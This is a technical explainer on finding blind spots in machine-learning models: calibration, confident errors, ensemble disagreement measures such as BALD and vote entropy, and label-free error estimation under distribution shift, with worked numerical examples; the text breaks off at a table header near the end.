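# Finding a Model's Blind Spots with Ensemble Disagreement, Active Learning and Out-of-Distribution Detection

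## Errors that a model does not flag

A deployed machine-learning model makes predictions on unlabeled inputs, and some of those predictions are wrong. Finding the correct answers takes money or expert time, so the people who run the model can check only a few. Research on blind spots studies how to choose which ones to check. A *blind spot* is a group of related inputs on which a model is wrong for a common reason, often with high confidence. The usual approach is to compute a *signal* for each unchecked input, a number that should be high where the model is likely to be wrong. Low confidence in the prediction is the easiest signal to compute, but it misses errors made with high confidence, which is why much of the field exists.

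### Scores, probabilities and calibration

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For each class, a neural network computes a raw score, the *logit*, which can be any positive or negative number. The *softmax* function then turns the logits z₁ to zₙ into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

Suppose a network that sorts pictures into cats, dogs and rabbits produces the logits 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 58.3, so the probabilities are 0.936 for cat, 0.047 for dog and 0.017 for rabbit. The prediction is "cat", and its *confidence* is the largest probability, 0.936. This calculation doesn't check whether the prediction is correct. The probabilities must sum to 1 over the network's three classes, so even a picture of a horse gets probabilities for only cat, dog and rabbit. If one logit is well above the others,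 the confidence is high.

*Calibration* is the match between a model's stated confidence and the share of its predictions that are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Researchers measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. If a model gets 80 of 100 predictions right at confidence 0.9 and 60 of 100 right at confidence 0.6, the gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the expected calibration error is 0.05.

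Overconfidence is no longer the general rule for image classifiers. Guo and colleagues found it in the deep networks of 2017, and people still repeat it as a general fact about neural networks. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested newer architectures on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs, and found them underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with a calibration error of 0.094, mostly from underconfidence. Under *distribution shift*, when the inputs a model meets in use come from a different distribution than its training data, confidence generally rose relative to accuracy in every architecture they tested. This made the older networks more overconfident, while most of the newer ones became better calibrated or slightly overconfident.

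Large language models can also state a confidence with each answer, but how reliable it is depends heavily on the model and the task. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The model's mean stated chance of resolving a conjecture was 0.617, and the observed rate was 0.103. On a test of naming a text's author, reported in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 named the wrong person at a stated confidence of 80% or more in only 0.3% of its answers, against 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a question-answering audit of models from six labs, found that in one arm of the test, 72% of the wrong answers that came with a number had a confidence of about 80 or higher out of 100. This does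 not conflict with the 0.3%, which is a share of all answers, because a model can make few confident errors overall and still be confident in most of its errors.

### Confident errors and the white dog

Calibration describes a model's average accuracy at each confidence level, so it is of limited use for finding individual mistakes. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 10,000 predictions at confidence 0.99, about 100 of them will be wrong, and those will have the same confidence as the correct ones.

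It helps to separate errors by the model's confidence in the wrong prediction. A *low-confidence error* is one made with low confidence, such as a wrong label at 0.4, and a reviewer who checks the least confident predictions will eventually find it. A *confident error* is one made with high confidence, and the same reviewer is unlikely ever to reach it. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, use the older names "known unknowns" for low-confidence errors and "unknown unknowns" for confident ones. They let the system's designer choose the threshold between the two.

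Their example is a classifier for cats and dogs. The training pictures show black dogs, white cats and brown cats. Nose shape, whiskers and eyes would help to tell the animals apart, but colour alone separates the classes perfectly in this data, so a model may learn to use only colour. A model that does this labels a white dog "cat" with high confidence. More training on the same pictures would not help, because the colour rule makes no mistakes on them. A test set from the same source would not reveal the problem either.

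The example also explains why such errors come in groups. The model does not slip on one unlucky photograph; it applies a bad rule, and the rule fails on every white dog. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore assume that confident errors caused by biased training data cluster in certain parts of the feature space, and they cite earlier work that observed this in practice. They need a further assumption, that the available features can describe the cluster. If nothing in the data distinguished white dogs from white cats, one discovered error would say nothing about where to look for the next, and no search could beat blind guessing. (When both assumptions hold, a search can work outward from the errors it has already found.)

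In medical imaging, *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) defines an error slice as a coherent subset of images on which a classifier consistently does worse. The images in a slice share an attribute, such as the scan's view or the patient's demographic group, and the error rate is far higher on images with that attribute than on images without it.

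Some confident errors occur because the model's confidence scale is off. To rule this out, *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) first calibrated its classifiers by temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single number fitted on held-out data, so that any remaining confident errors would be systematic. Such rescaling does not help detect the white dog mistaken for a cat. With only two classes, it changes every confidence by the same rule and preserves their order, so the white dog keeps its rank among the white cats.

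### Two kinds of uncertainty

Much of the literature distinguishes between sources of a model's uncertainty, because a new label is useful only if the model can learn from it. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from what the model has not learned, and it should shrink as training data accumulate. *JUCAL* (2026) describes the limiting case, in which someone who knows the exact probability of each label for a given input has no epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from noise or ambiguity that remains even for a perfect model, as when a photograph is too blurred for anyone to tell a cat from a dog. More photographs of the same quality would not reduce it, but an additional measurement might.

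Whether uncertainty counts as chance (aleatoric) or missing knowledge (epistemic) depends on how the problem is described. A coin toss is pure chance to most observers, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that full knowledge of the coin's physical state would allow better guesses, so the same uncertainty can be described as missing knowledge. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues more broadly that researchers use the two terms in different ways and that two concepts are too few for everything they want to express. The terms are still useful as a rough guide. The white dog is a case of missing knowledge, and the model's confidence gives no sign of it.

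### The loop and its signals

Most systems for finding and repairing errors run the same loop. A signal ranks a *pool* of unlabelled inputs. An *oracle*, a source of true labels such as a human expert, a measurement or a simulation, labels the top-ranked inputs. The developers correct the model, usually by retraining it with the new labels, and then compute the signal again because the corrected model has different weak points.

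Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, replayed this loop for programs that detect malicious Android apps. Each detector started with 67,953 labelled apps from 2021. Every month from January 2022 to December 2024, it classified the new apps, which numbered between about 1,700 and 5,600 in the months the study evaluated. It then received true labels for the 400 apps that its score marked as most uncertain, and updated on them before the next month's apps came in.

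Three signals recur in this work besides plain confidence:

- *Ensemble disagreement* measures how far the predictions of several models, given the same task, differ on one input.
- *Active learning* uses an acquisition function, a rule that scores each unlabelled input by how informative its label should be.
- An *out-of-distribution (OOD) score* is a number meant to be higher the less an input resembles the training data.

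These methods come from research communities that long used separate tests. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that all scores meant to separate a classifier's failures from its correct predictions should be compared on the same test, by how well they identify actual failures. By that measure, ensemble disagreement is no use on the white dog if every member of the ensemble has learned to rely on colour.

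### How to judge a signal

The most common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For finding errors, it is the probability that the signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong prediction as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Ranking and calibration are independent properties, as Jaeger and colleagues stress. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, illustrate this with two imaginary stock-market models. Model A is right 95% of the time and always assigns a confidence of 0.95, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no lower when it is wrong. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but it assigns 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. An investor who ignores every prediction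 at 0.4 would therefore never lose, even though the model is poorly calibrated. The conjecture study by Khaitan and colleagues found a milder case, in which the stated chances were far too high but tended to be higher for the problems that the model went on to resolve.

A *risk-coverage curve* gives more detail than a single number. It plots the error rate among accepted predictions (the risk) against the share accepted (the coverage), with predictions accepted in order from most to least confident. In an example from Galil and colleagues, a small image classifier with about 95% accuracy overall has an error rate of about 0.5% on the 80% of images where it is most confident. Other models gain much less. EfficientNet-V2-XL, which had the worst AUROC of the 523 ImageNet classifiers they tested, never exceeds 95% accuracy at any coverage. ViT-B/32-SAM, which is less accurate overall, exceeds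 95% at every coverage below one half.

Even a good AUROC can hide confident errors. Take a classifier that makes 1,000 predictions, 900 right and 100 wrong, and two signals that rank them. Signal A places 90 of the errors at the very bottom, below every correct prediction, and the other 10 at the very top, above every correct prediction. Signal B places 810 correct predictions at the top, then all 100 errors, then the last 90 correct predictions. There are 90,000 ways to pair a wrong prediction with a right one. Each signal puts 81,000 of these pairs in the proper order, so both have an AUROC of 0.9. Their risk-coverage curves look nothing alike:

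| Share of predictions accepted | Error rate with signal A | Error rate with signal B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 50% | 2% | 0% |
| 81% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 91% | 1.1% | 11% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

The better signal depends on the task. A reviewer who checks the 90 least confident predictions finds 90 errors with signal A and none with signal B. But the remaining 10 errors are the most confident predictions under signal A, so the reviewer would reach them only after checking the other 990. A user who trusts only the most confident tenth of predictions does no better with signal A than with no signal.

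Researchers disagree about how much weight confident errors deserve when they reduce the curve to one number. The area under the curve gives these errors heavy weight because they stay among the accepted predictions at almost every coverage. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, regard this as a flaw. In their test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one method had both the more accurate classifier and the better ranking, but it scored worse on the area because of a few errors among its most confident predictions. When they looked at the misclassified images, they found ambiguous pictures and wrong labels. Herzog and colleagues prefer a version of the area because it emphasises confident errors. That seems the better choice for finding blind spots, provided that a person checks the most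 confident errors before blaming the model.

The malware detectors' uncertainty scores were weaker signals. Over the first six months of the evaluation, the AUROC of the 16 scores compared ranged from 0.54 to 0.74. A random 400 apps would have contained 11.7% of a month's errors on average, while the 400 that the scores marked as most uncertain contained between 17.2% and 30.6%. Every score therefore left more than two thirds of the errors outside the top 400. DRMD, the detector that captured the largest share of its errors this way, was also the best at detecting malware. Yet among the 1% of predictions in which it was most confident, 13.0% were wrong, a higher error rate than for its predictions as a whole.

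## How disagreement is measured and what it can reveal

If two models give different answers for the same input, at least one is wrong, so comparing them can reveal an error without a label. Researchers first used this to choose training examples, and later to estimate how often a model errs on unlabeled data. If both models give the same wrong answer, comparing them does not reveal the error.

### Query by committee

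In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) studied a learner that must find a yes-or-no rule from as few labels as possible. The rules that fit all the labels collected so far form the *version space*. The learner randomly draws a committee of an even number of rules from this space and looks for an input that half of them classify as positive and half as negative. It asks the oracle for that input's label and discards every rule that the answer contradicts. With a very large committee, each answer halves the version space and so provides one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can give.

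Their simplest example is the game of high-low. The oracle holds a hidden number between 0 and 1, and each answer reveals whether the queried number is above or below it. Suppose the answers so far place the hidden number between 0.4 and 0.6, and two committee members put it at 0.45 and 0.57. The members agree about 0.3, and its label would add nothing, but they disagree about 0.5, whose label would halve the interval. If a learner queries at random, 80% of its questions at this stage fall outside the interval and add nothing, and that share grows as the interval shrinks. Its error therefore falls only in inverse proportion to the number of labels, while the committee's error falls exponentially.

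Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, proved that a committee of two is enough for this exponential fall in some wider classes of problems, including linear classifiers. Their algorithm draws a random unlabelled input and picks two rules at random from the version space. It queries the input's label only if the two rules disagree, and otherwise discards the input. It stops after a long run of inputs without disagreement.

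They also showed that information gain alone is a poor guide to choosing queries. If there are two kinds of input, each with its own hidden threshold, a learner that queries only the first kind can gain a full bit from every answer and never improve on the second. The committee avoids this because its inputs arrive at random from both kinds, and its members keep disagreeing about the neglected kind.

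Both analyses assume that the labels contain no noise and that one of the available rules is exactly right. The correct rule then never leaves the version space, so if all the remaining rules agree on an input, their answer must be correct. Modern ensembles do not have this guarantee. In the example of the white dog, a committee drawn at random from the version space could contain both the colour rule and one based on nose shape. Ordinary training does not sample rules at random, and it may produce the colour rule every time because colour is the easier cue.

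### Making the members differ

A million identical networks hold no more information than one, as Krogh and Vedelsby observed in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994). Developers therefore need some source of variation among the members, and they commonly use one or more of these:

- *Random seeds.* Training starts from random weights and presents the examples in a random order. Repeating it with another seed gives a different network from the same data. Researchers call a set of such networks a deep ensemble.
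- *Data subsets.* Each member learns from a different sample of the training data.
- *Dropout.* During training, this technique switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. If the developer leaves it on at prediction time, every pass through the one network gives a slightly different answer, and each pass counts as a member.
- *Different architectures or training data.* Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, combined five pretrained image networks of different designs in one of their ensembles.

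Seeds and subsets require a full training run for each member, whereas dropout needs only extra passes. Rounding one network's weights to different precisions takes even less compute, but it seems to give a weaker signal. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) tested this on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters and 4,199 test questions. The uncertainty of the 8-bit copy's own answer detected errors with an AUROC of 0.682, and disagreement with a coarser copy was not measurably better. Asking the same model again with the answer options in another order helped more. What the disagreement measured also depended on the rounding. With a 3-bit copy, disagreement tended to be lower where the 8-bit copy was more uncertain (a rank correlation of −0.41), and with a 6-bit copy it tended to be higher (+0.41), so it evidently reflected in part the damage done by rounding.

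At the other extreme, researchers can compare a model with an entirely separate one. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measured how improbable one language model's answer was under another model.

### Vote entropy, variance and BALD

Once the members have made their predictions, there are several ways to turn them into a number. Most of them use *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

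H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats, and two equally likely classes have an entropy of 0.693 nats.

*Vote entropy* looks only at the class that each member predicts. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan (1999), in *Committee-Based Sample Selection For Probabilistic Classifiers*, take the entropy of the vote shares and divide it by its largest possible value:

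D = −(1 / log min(k, C)) × Σ (V꜀/k) log(V꜀/k)

Here k is the number of members, C the number of classes, and V꜀ the number of votes for class c. The score is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for the most even split possible.

They illustrate it with a machine that flips coins of different colours. Each colour has its own fixed chance of heads, and the learner must predict heads or tails. All four members of a committee estimate the red coin's chance of heads at 0.55 or 0.60. These estimates are close to even, so each member's prediction has high entropy. But the members agree that heads is more likely, so more flips of the red coin are unlikely to change the prediction. For the blue coin, two members estimate 0.45 and two estimate 0.55. Each member's entropy is about as high as for red, but the members disagree on whether to predict heads or tails.

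*Variance* uses the probabilities themselves. For each class, it is the average squared distance between a member's probability and the mean over all members.

The third measure goes by the name BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, began with the question of how much a label should reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. Computing that directly is usually intractable because a model may have a huge number of parameters. But the information that a label carries about the parameters equals the information that the parameters carry about the label, and the second quantity requires only predicted probabilities:

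BALD = H(average of the members' predictions) − average of H(each member's prediction)

The first term is the total uncertainty of the ensemble. The second is the uncertainty of the individual members, which in the ideal case is the aleatoric part. The difference is large only if the ensemble as a whole is unsure while each member is sure, so the members must "confidently disagree", as *Galaxy Zoo* (2019) puts it in a study of galaxy images. In theory the members should come from a Bayesian posterior, a distribution that weights each possible model by its plausibility given the data. In practice, according to *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023), people often use BALD without Bayesian updating, for example with dropout.

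The measures can rank the same inputs differently. The table shows all three measures for the coins. The green coin is the third coin in Argamon-Engelson and Dagan's example.

| Coin | Members' chances of heads | Vote entropy | Variance | BALD (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.55, 0.55, 0.60, 0.60 | 0 | 0.0006 | 0.001 |
| Blue | 0.45, 0.45, 0.55, 0.55 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| Green | 0.48, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.031 | 0.085 |

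Vote entropy ranks blue first because its vote is tied. The other two measures rank green first by a wide margin, because the estimates for green range from 0.48 to 0.95 while those for blue differ by only 0.1. There is a good case for vote entropy if only the predicted label matters, but it discards too much information if the probabilities matter too.

Variance and BALD are closely related. The entropy formula measures the surprise at an outcome of probability p as −log p. Kirsch and Gal show that replacing −log p with the simpler 1 − p makes BALD exactly the sum of the variances over all classes, a result they credit to Smith and Gal (2018).

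Three cases with two members and two classes show what BALD can and cannot detect. The probabilities are for class A.

| Members' predictions | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | BALD (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.99, but the true class is B | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

In the first case, one member is confidently wrong and the BALD score is high. In the second, both members are unsure for the same reason, perhaps because the photograph is blurred, and the score is zero. That score is correct if another label would teach the model nothing, but the prediction is still no better than chance. Total entropy is at its maximum here, so anyone looking for errors rather than useful labels should check it too.

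Total entropy cannot detect the third case, a confident error that both members share. No formula that uses only these predictions can, because they would be exactly the same if the true class were A.

### Disagreement and the error of an average

For numerical predictions, the relation between disagreement and error is exact. Krogh and Vedelsby derived it in a few lines. Let the members predict V₁ to Vₙ, let V̄ be their average, and let f be the true value. Each member's error splits into two parts:

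Vᵢ − f = (Vᵢ − V̄) + (V̄ − f)

Squaring both sides gives

(Vᵢ − f)² = (Vᵢ − V̄)² + (V̄ − f)² + 2(Vᵢ − V̄)(V̄ − f)

Now average over the members. The last term disappears, because the deviations from an average sum to zero. What remains, after rearranging, is

(V̄ − f)² = average of (Vᵢ − f)² − average of (Vᵢ − V̄)²

The squared error of the average prediction equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their predictions, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the *ambiguity*. The same holds for a weighted average if the weights sum to one, and for predicted probabilities scored by squared error against a true label of 0 or 1.

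Only the ambiguity can be computed without labels. If three members predict 9, 10 and 11, their average is 10 and their ambiguity is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67, whatever the true value is.

| True value | Members' squared errors | Average squared error | Ambiguity | Squared error of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 20 | 121, 100, 81 | 100.67 | 0.67 | 100 |

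Where the members differ widely, some of them must be far from the truth, although their average may still be right. The ensemble's squared error can't be negative, so the members' average squared error is at least as large as the ambiguity. But low ambiguity does not necessarily imply low error, as the second row shows and Krogh and Vedelsby note. If all members share a strong bias, they compute similar functions and agree even on inputs far from the training data.

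For the same reason, they want the members to disagree. If two ensembles have equally accurate members, the one with more ambiguity makes the better average prediction. They therefore suggest training each member on a different part of the data, although each member then has fewer examples to learn from. In their experiments this sometimes lowered the ensemble's error and sometimes raised it.

Ambiguity can correlate strongly with error in a favourable setting. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small networks to imitate a square wave, which jumps between two levels, and the networks disagreed mostly where they were wrong. In a second experiment, they added training examples one at a time. Choosing the input with the greatest ambiguity among 800 random candidates gave a clearly lower error than adding random inputs, and the results varied less from run to run. The setting was favourable because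 the function had only one variable and networks that err near a jump are unlikely to err in the same way.

### When the disagreement rate equals the error rate

Disagreement can also serve to estimate how many errors a model makes in a whole data set, without finding them one by one. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers and counted how often the two predicted different classes on unlabelled test images. If each network has an error rate of e, this disagreement rate could in principle lie anywhere between 0 (the errors are identical) and 2e (the networks never err on the same image). Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) had already noticed that it comes out close to e for networks trained on separate data. Jiang and colleagues found nearly the same for two networks trained on the same data with different seeds. Their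 results for CIFAR-10 are averages over 100 networks, each trained on 10,000 pictures:

| What differs between the two runs | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the examples | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training data | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Training data and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |

Across networks of different widths, depths and batch sizes, the disagreement rate also tracked small differences in test error.

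They explain this by the calibration of the ensemble, not of a single network. For a very large number of training runs on a two-class problem, let q be the share of runs that predict class 0 for a given input. The ensemble is calibrated if, among all inputs with the same q, a fraction q belongs to class 0. They prove that for a calibrated ensemble, the expected disagreement between two random runs equals the expected test error of one run.

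The proof compares the two quantities at each value of q. For inputs where 80% of the runs predict class 0, two randomly chosen runs disagree with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, since either run can be the one that predicts class 0. Calibration means that 80% of these inputs belong to class 0, and 20% of the runs get them wrong. The other 20% belong to class 1, and 80% of the runs get those wrong. The error rate is therefore also 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Both quantities are 2q(1 − q) for any q, so they are equal for the data set as a whole. They match because the true labels within each such group are distributed just like the votes, so comparing a run with the truth gives the same result on average as comparing it with another run.

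The theorem extends to more than two classes. When calibration is imperfect, the gap between disagreement and error is at most a particular measure of the ensemble's calibration error. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, this limit was loose, at three to four times the actual gap.

The equality is of limited use for finding blind spots because it holds only for totals across all inputs. Many inputs have more disagreement than error and many have less, and the differences cancel. Suppose that two runs on a two-class problem each have an error rate of 10% and disagree on 10% of the inputs, as the theorem predicts. With two classes, the runs disagree only where one is wrong and the other is right. Each run is therefore wrong alone on 5% of the inputs, and both are wrong together on another 5%. Checking every disagreement would find only half of each run's errors, even though the estimate of the error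 rate is perfect.

More runs would expose more of these errors only if the ensemble is calibrated. If q is 1, every run predicts class 0, so calibration requires every such input to belong to class 0. An ensemble calibrated in this sense therefore has no unanimous errors. The white dog that every run labels "cat" violates this condition, and a large group of such inputs would make the disagreement rate too low by about the size of the group.

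Kirsch and Gal object that the argument is circular. Checking whether the ensemble is calibrated on new data requires labels for that data, and anyone with those labels could measure the error directly. (Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their published version after reading a draft of the critique.) Without labels, one has to assume that calibration carries over from familiar data. Kirsch and Gal tested this assumption by training 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluating them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. On both sets, calibration got worse as they included inputs with more disagreement, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The guarantee is therefore weakest on the inputs with the most disagreement, where a user would most want to rely on it.

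They also shortened the proof, which makes the result easier to understand. The expected disagreement rate is the error rate implied by the ensemble's probabilities. In a two-class problem, if the ensemble gives class 0 a probability of 0.8, two random draws from its predictions will differ 32% of the time. If the ensemble is calibrated, 80% of such inputs do belong to class 0, so a random draw will also be wrong 32% of the time. The same reasoning applies to the output probabilities of a single calibrated network, so no ensemble is necessary. The disagreement rate in the theorem therefore reflects total uncertainty, including noise in the data, and unlike BALD it does not isolate what the model has yet to learn.

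Kirsch and Gal dispute the explanation more than the observation. In their experiments, test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, with a roughly constant offset, even where calibration was poor. They concede that their calibration measures don't explain this.

### Estimating error on shifted data

Label-free estimates would be most useful under distribution shift, when old test results no longer apply. The theorem still holds under shift if the ensemble is calibrated on the new data. Jiang and colleagues tried this with PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They trained pairs of networks on one style and tested them on the others. With pretrained networks, disagreement stayed close to error in all but three combinations, and nothing in the unlabelled pictures identified those three. The exceptions were networks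 trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

Later work relaxed the requirement that the two rates be equal. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) reports that Baek and colleagues (2022) found many shifts under which the agreement between models on new data is a linear function of their agreement on familiar data. A developer with a collection of models can fit this line without new labels and use it to predict accuracy on the new data from known accuracies on the familiar data. The method depends on accuracy following the same line.

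*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the broadest recent test, compared ten label-free methods, including this one, on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted data sets. Most methods ranked performance well when the images were artificially corrupted, but they generally failed on natural shifts, such as new camera locations, different backgrounds or a different mix of people. Earlier studies had relied heavily on artificial corruptions, so their good results probably reflect the choice of test more than the quality of the methods.

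Many alternatives to measuring disagreement use only one model. A typical one, average thresholded confidence, starts with labelled data similar to the training data. If the model is right on 90% of it, the developer finds the confidence threshold that 90% of the predictions exceed. If only 75% of the predictions on new data exceed the same threshold, the estimated accuracy is 75%. Kirsch and Gal report that, in the paper that introduced this method, it estimated accuracy better than the disagreement rate did, but its estimates also got worse as the shift grew. The method is vulnerable to confident errors because it counts every wrong prediction above the threshold as correct.

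*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) adds a check that can expose some of these errors by measuring how evenly the predictions spread over the classes. Suppose that ten classes are equally common in the new data, but the model assigns 90% of the inputs to just two of them. Those two classes contain only 20% of the inputs, so at least 70% of the predictions must be wrong and accuracy can't exceed 30%, however confident the model is. In the paper's comparison, measures that combine confidence with this spread generally gave the best estimates. The check requires some idea of how common the classes really are, and the combined measures can work poorly when a few classes dominate the data. The check also works on the whole data set, so it can show that something is wrong but not which inputs are affected.

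*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) identifies a common cause of such failures. Existing methods take all their evidence from the model being evaluated, so a shift that biases the model's predictions also biases the evidence. The paper adds a separate foundation model (a large model trained on broad data) as a second source of evidence. The two models are again a kind of ensemble, with the second chosen because it was trained differently.

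Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) look for the worst-case error on new data instead of a best estimate. They train a second model, the critic, to agree with the evaluated model on familiar data and disagree with it as much as possible on the new data. The critic's disagreement is an upper limit on the error if the true labels differ from the model's predictions no more than the critic's predictions do. The limit is too low if training fails to find the critic that disagrees most. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) repeated their experiments on 11 image benchmarks, with 130 combinations of distribution shift and model, and proposed a new training objective that came closer to the largest achievable disagreement.

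Even a perfectly trained critic has a blind spot in this design. The critic consists of a new final layer on top of the evaluated model's frozen weights, so it can use only features the model already computes. Suppose those features record an animal's colour and nothing else that separates cats from dogs. The critic then cannot disagree with the model about white dogs without also disagreeing about the white cats in the familiar data, where it is trained to agree.

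Theory suggests that a better formula would not remove the need for assumptions. A standard upper bound on error under distribution shift includes a term, λ, for how the labels in the new data relate to those in the old. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that any meaningful guarantee requires some control over this relationship, and that λ generally cannot be estimated without labels from the new data. However, a modest number of labels is enough to estimate the error rate directly. If a model is wrong on 10% of its inputs, labelling 400 randomly chosen inputs estimates the error rate to within about three percentage points, with 95% confidence and no assumption about calibration.

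## Why separately trained models make the same mistakes

Developers usually give every member of an ensemble the same training data, the same kind of network and the same training procedure. Each of these three factors can lead all the members to the same wrong answer, and changing the random seed leaves all three factors the same.

### Gaps in the training data

If the training data contain nothing about some kind of input, every ensemble member lacks the same information. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a simplified example with two kinds of input, region 0 and region 1. All training examples come from region 0, where each label is a fair coin toss. In region 1, every label equals a hidden bit J, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and has no effect on region 0. The task is to predict a label in region 1.

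A million examples from region 0 give no information about J, so the best prediction in region 1 is still 50–50. A single label from region 1 reveals J and so determines every other label there. All 0.693 nats of uncertainty come from not knowing J, since anyone who knew it would predict perfectly. The usual formula therefore counts this uncertainty as epistemic, but it doesn't fit the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data removes. Young resolves the conflict by dividing epistemic uncertainty into a part that shrinks with more data of the same kind and a part that shrinks only with data from a different source. For the classifier of cats and dogs, a labelled white dog would be data from a different source.

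Real training sets rarely exclude a kind of input completely. Young allows for this by drawing a small share of the examples from region 1 and adding noise to the labels there. If that share is 1 in 10,000 and 10% of the labels in region 1 are wrong, the formula guarantees that at least a quarter of the original uncertainty remains after 7,800 training examples. If the share is ten times smaller, the same guarantee holds for ten times as many examples.

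An ideal model would at least have low confidence in region 1, which would flag the input for a reviewer. The white dog is a harder case because the model makes up for missing training data by applying a rule it learned from other examples.

### Limits of the model family

A network of a given size and design can represent only certain functions. If the correct function is not among them, all members of the ensemble can only approximate it, and more data would not help. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measured how much of the members' error stays hidden for this reason.

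A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and its *loss* is −log of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Some of this loss is irreducible because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, the reducible loss, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. For a calibrated model, it equals the information in the preceding text that the model fails to use, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues equate with epistemic uncertainty. Even a perfectly calibrated model can have a large reducible loss. For example, a model that always gives each word a probability equal to its overall frequency is calibrated, but it uses none of the information in the preceding text.

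The reducible loss of an average member splits into two parts:

average member loss − irreducible loss = (average member loss − ensemble loss) + (ensemble loss − irreducible loss)

The first bracket is the *visible* part, which the paper also calls the spread. It is the amount by which pooling the members' predictions reduces the loss, and it is zero if they all agree. The second bracket is the *shared* part, the loss that remains after pooling. This split does for probabilities what Krogh and Vedelsby's identity does for squared errors.

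The pooling method matters here. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mainly average the logarithms of the members' probabilities and rescale the result so that it sums to 1. Suppose two members give class A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their odds for A are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, the pooled odds are 3 to 1, and the pooled probability is 0.75. If the true class is certain, so that the irreducible loss is zero, the parts are as follows, in nats:

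| True class | Average member loss | Visible part | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.399 | 0.112 | 0.288 |
| B | 1.498 | 0.112 | 1.386 |

The visible part is the same in both rows, so we can compute it without a label, but the shared part is almost five times as large if the true class is B.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues computed the spread for 72 comparisons between public language models and for a series of their own small character-level models. The spread falls as N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ is between about 0.08 and 0.20. The shared part falls faster than the spread in all six series they fitted. The table shows five of these series and the change that the fitted exponents imply for a model with ten times as many parameters.

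| Model series | Exponent, visible part | Exponent, shared part | Change in visible part | Change in shared part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
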